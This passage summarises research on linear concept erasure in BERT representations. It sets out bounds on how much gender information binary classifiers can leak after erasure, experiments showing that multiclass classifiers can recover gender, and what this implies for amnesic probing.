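Ravfogel and colleagues prove that when a classifier has two outputs, its prediction can't leak more information about the concept than the guarded vectors do. Their proof assumes that the concept is guarded against predictors that output only which side of a boundary a vector is on, which equal class means alone don't guarantee. A second result, based on accuracy, is that if two equally common groups are guarded so well that no linear classifier beats chance by 2 points, the shares of the two groups that a binary classifier assigns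 to a given class differ by at most 4 points.

Experiments on BERT's biography vectors support the distinction. After R-LACE had erased gender, classifiers trained to tell apart the two professions in each of 15 pairs revealed little about gender in their predictions. But multiclass classifiers trained specifically to leak gender through their choice of label recovered almost all the gender information with 4 to 8 labels. The second result shows that such classifiers exist, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary classifier for many professions would leak.

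For amnesic probing, the danger is smaller than these adversarial classifiers suggest, because the model's output layer is frozen and can't adapt to the erasure. But BERT's output layer chooses among thousands of words, and it may already respond to combinations of features that a linear eraser leaves in place. If BERT's predictions stay the same after linear erasure, we can conclude that they didn't depend on the deleted directions, but they could still depend on the concept.
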